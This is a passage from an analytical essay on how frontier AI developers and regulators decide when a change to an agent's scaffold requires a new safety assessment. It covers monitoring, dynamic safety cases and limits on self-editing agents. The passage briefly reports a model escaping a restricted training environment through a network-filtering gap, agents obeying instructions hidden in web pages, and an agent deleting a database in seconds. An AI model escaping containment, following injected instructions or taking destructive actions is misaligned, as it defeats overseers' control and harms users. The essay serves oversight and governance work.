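In both documents, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in use, because scaffolds keep improving. But showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. To account for this, OpenAI allows safety margins and, in some cases, treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. Neither document gives the size of a margin.

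OpenAI has since tied one safeguard to the scaffold. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Giving Astra a tool therefore triggers monitoring, but not a new assessment. OpenAI also promised in the post to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate".

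### Regular testing at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Some companies rely more on a schedule than on a list of changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that compared three policies, found that evaluations typically take place during training and before and after deployment. A test after deployment would cover the December change only if the testers used the new scaffold.

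In version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trigger is a significantly more capable model. The December change involves no new model, so its effects would ordinarily wait for the next regular risk report. The October 2024 version came closer to the scaffold premise by treating six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods as grounds for a full assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. Calendar time is a crude measure, but a trigger based on it does not depend on anyone noticing a particular change or judging it important.

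The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also rely on regular tests. For each dangerous level of capability, the company sets a lower alert threshold, which is meant to warn it before a model could reach the dangerous level between tests. Testers give the model scaffolding so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. The December change would not trigger a new round of tests, but it could use up some of the margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. If that margin shrinks too fast, Google DeepMind can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

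### The European code and the Californian law

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Of these texts, its safety and security chapter comes closest to naming a new scaffold as a trigger. Signatories must update a model's report if the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The chapter's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities from added tools or more computing power at the time of use, and material changes in how the model is integrated into AI systems.

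Memory often works through tools, and subagents use more computing power, so the list covers both December additions. The developer must still judge whether their effects are material. The chapter also requires a signatory to finish the update before a deliberate change to the model reaches the European market. It is less clear whether adding memory changes the model or only the product around it.

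OpenAI's summary of its European duties gives narrower examples. It mentions further training, integrations into OpenAI's own systems and serious incidents, but not additional tools or computing power, which are two of the most common ways scaffolds grow. The omission does not remove the duty, because these are only examples, but an employee working from the summary could miss those changes.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it identifies one.

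On the more natural reading, the December change does not qualify. Under the law, the computing power used to train a model includes what is used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model. A memory file does not modify the model. A regulator could argue that customers receive a substantially different system, but the law's wording refers to the model.

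OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law, but the document doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage lists reasons to update a model's report, and OpenAI limits that list to models subject to the EU AI Act. A Californian customer therefore can't tell from the document whether new memory software would lead to a new transparency report. The Preparedness Framework has broader wording about "significant new features", but the law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the Preparedness Framework may not be binding in the same way.

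| Rule | When the developer would have to reassess after the December change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Before launch, if the June reports no longer apply |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | When there are reasonable grounds to think the June justification no longer holds |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Ordinarily, in the next regular risk report |
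| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 versions | In the next round of tests |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | When the change is material; before launch if it counts as a change to the model |
| California's SB 53 | Probably never, unless the developer counts it as a substantial modification |

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addressed an earlier stage, model training. It proposes structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, an "aspirational north star", but OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable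 models after one of them escaped a restricted environment through a gap in network filtering (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

The approval process is stricter than the one for ambiguous product changes. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, it works as follows:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
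2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for gaps in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

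The dissent report would be a good place to challenge the scaffold premise because its author has no stake in the training team's schedule. The fourth step is also close to what a scaffold trigger requires, because a new fact suspends the argument until somebody has checked it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the company can stop the model output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

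In these accounts, a training run, a newly discovered problem or a move to the next stage starts a review or a pause. A scaffold change to a released model is not in itself any of these. The June model has already passed the last review, and adding memory does not involve a new training run. The September rules could apply indirectly if a change to the software around a model in training opened a security flaw.

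### Recording and disclosing configurations

A developer can't decide whether to reassess a configuration without knowing that it has changed. Gertler and colleagues propose a portable specification of the scaffold, which would provide a versioned record of which model ran in which scaffold. For the June model, such a record might work like this:

1. In June, the developer records the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and settings for memory, compaction and subagents. It stores them with the test results as configuration A.
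2. In December, software records the new settings as configuration B and lists the differences.
3. A reviewer checks which claims in the safety case depend on the parts that changed. A claim that a filter sees the whole of a dangerous request, for example, depends on there being no subagents.
4. The developer reopens those claims and leaves the others alone.

The record has to come from the running system, because a record of the installed program would miss settings that the provider changes from a server, as OpenAI can with Codex. The contents of the system's memory may also change every day. Treating each new note as a new configuration would make the record useless, so the developer would probably record the memory software and its limits, and test separately what happens as notes accumulate.

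This remedy takes the least effort, and the others depend on it. But a list of differences does not show which of them matter, and the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters.

Mandatory disclosure would make part of the record public. Zhang and colleagues want researchers who compare agents to disclose the scaffold, and a regulator could require the same in system cards and product documents. Customers could then see whether the tested configuration resembled the one they were buying. Anthropic's kernel result for Opus 4.6 would also have been more useful if the company had described the experimental scaffold it used.

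Full disclosure could help attackers, and developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which kinds of tools, memory and subagents the tests included, and give the code only to an outside evaluator. With either kind of disclosure, someone would still have to test the new configuration.

### The cost of testing each configuration

*Safety Under Scaffolding* argues for testing configurations individually, because the same scaffold can affect two models in opposite directions. This can require many tests. A product with three models, four sets of tools, three permission modes, and separate on/off switches for memory and subagents would have 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 configurations.

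Gringras gave 2,617 questions to each combination of model and scaffold. Doing the same for 144 configurations would take about 377,000 responses. Most of those questions were short, and long agent tasks cost far more. Mahajan and a co-author spent $6,000 running one biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro. At that price, running it on all 144 configurations would cost $864,000. Most models are cheaper than a pro mode, but a developer would also need more than one benchmark.

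Pairwise testing is a standard way for software engineers to reduce such numbers. They choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of options occurs together at least once. In this example, 12 configurations are enough. One would combine memory with subagents, and another memory with the loosest permissions.

Pairwise testing would reveal many interactions that separate tests miss, but it would miss a danger that appears only when three options are combined. For example, an agent might cause harm only when it has a browser, saved notes and permission to act without being asked. The developer could also test the combinations an attacker would most want, along with the fullest and simplest scaffolds, since the fullest is not always the strongest.

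Even 12 configurations make rare failures harder to rule out. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 trials evenly among them and sees no failures. Each configuration gets about 83 trials, so by the earlier rule of thumb the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 3.6 per cent. The developer must run more tests, accept a weaker conclusion for each configuration, or argue that results from one apply to the others, which is the assumption the tests were meant to check.

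The cost of testing all 12 configurations for a dangerous capability is easiest to justify when the model is near the threshold for that capability. If the model falls far below the threshold in every strong scaffold that testers can build, running all those tests would waste money. But testers can't tell from a model's distance from a capability threshold how often an agent will obey instructions hidden in a web page. A product with memory, a browser and access to email needs a separate test for that, however weak the model is.

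### Scaffolds built by customers and by agents

Many configurations belong to someone other than the model's developer. Buhl and colleagues don't count companies that build products on a frontier model as developers, so in their scheme the company that made the model must explain why a system is safe. That company can't test a customer's scaffold it has never seen. The customer usually lacks the money and expertise to test for severe risks, and it would be unwise to give thousands of companies a set of test tasks on building weapons.

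The model's developer and its customers could divide the work. The developer would test several strong scaffolds and publish the limits within which the results apply, such as a maximum number of subagents or no access to a command line. A customer who stays within those limits could cite the results, and one who goes beyond them would have to run further tests or ask the developer to. This resembles the arrangement Barrett and colleagues sketched for their robotics company. Published limits would not constrain an attacker, so the developer would still need a wide margin or safeguards on its own servers.

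An agent that edits its own scaffold, as Hermes does when it writes new skills, would be unusable if every edit required a new assessment. Forbidding all edits would be safe but would remove a feature that people want.

A middle course is to assess the whole range of edits the agent is allowed to make. The scaffold might let the agent change its notes and skills but not its permissions, its monitor or the number of subagents it can start. The safety case would then cover every configuration the agent could reach through these edits. Testers can't try every configuration, but they can examine agents after weeks of changes and look for the edits that raise the risk most. Code outside the agent's control would have to enforce the limits and log each edit. Lin and colleagues set limits of this kind on the editing agent in their automated search.

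### Safety cases that respond to indicators

None of these methods detects when an outsider has invented a better scaffold. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a way to keep a safety case up to date in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They adapted it from the self-driving car industry, where engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. They demonstrated it on a safety case template for cyberattack capabilities. The method partly automates revision, so the developer does not have to rebuild the whole case by hand after each change.

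In the earlier example, three additions worth 8 points each could raise a tested score of 60 to 84, above the threshold of 80.

1. The developer links the scaffold premise to an indicator, the total gain since the original test, and sets a limit of 10 points.
2. Monitoring staff update the indicator with the developer's own tests, public leaderboards and new research.
3. The first addition brings the total gain to 8 points, which is within the limit. The second brings it to 16, so software marks the premise as doubtful, along with every claim that depends on it.
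4. A person reviews the case while the score is still 76. The developer can then gather new evidence, add safeguards or hold back the third addition.

The indicator measures the total gain from a fixed starting point, which prevents the mistake of approving each addition separately. It also avoids the circularity in the Preparedness Framework, because the developer decides in advance what would reopen the case. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already records "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and a gain of 10 points could be one of them.

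An indicator works only if somebody can observe what it measures. Public leaderboards won't show a criminal group's private scaffold and rarely include dangerous tasks, so a developer may have to infer progress in cyberattacks from progress in ordinary programming, even though gains in one can be much larger than in the other. A limit set too low would also produce frequent false alarms, and reviewers might start to dismiss them as readily as Claude Code's users approve its requests.

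Indicators based on live use also take a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use being monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. A fast agent can do a great deal in that hour, given that Crane's database was deleted in nine seconds.

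The developer also needs to be able to act on an alert. In a hosted product, it can switch off memory and subagents while it investigates, and customers keep the model they had in June. That is a much easier decision than withdrawing the model. If the scaffold runs on a customer's own computer, the developer can only restrict or cut off access to the model, and it can't do even that if the customer has downloaded the weights.
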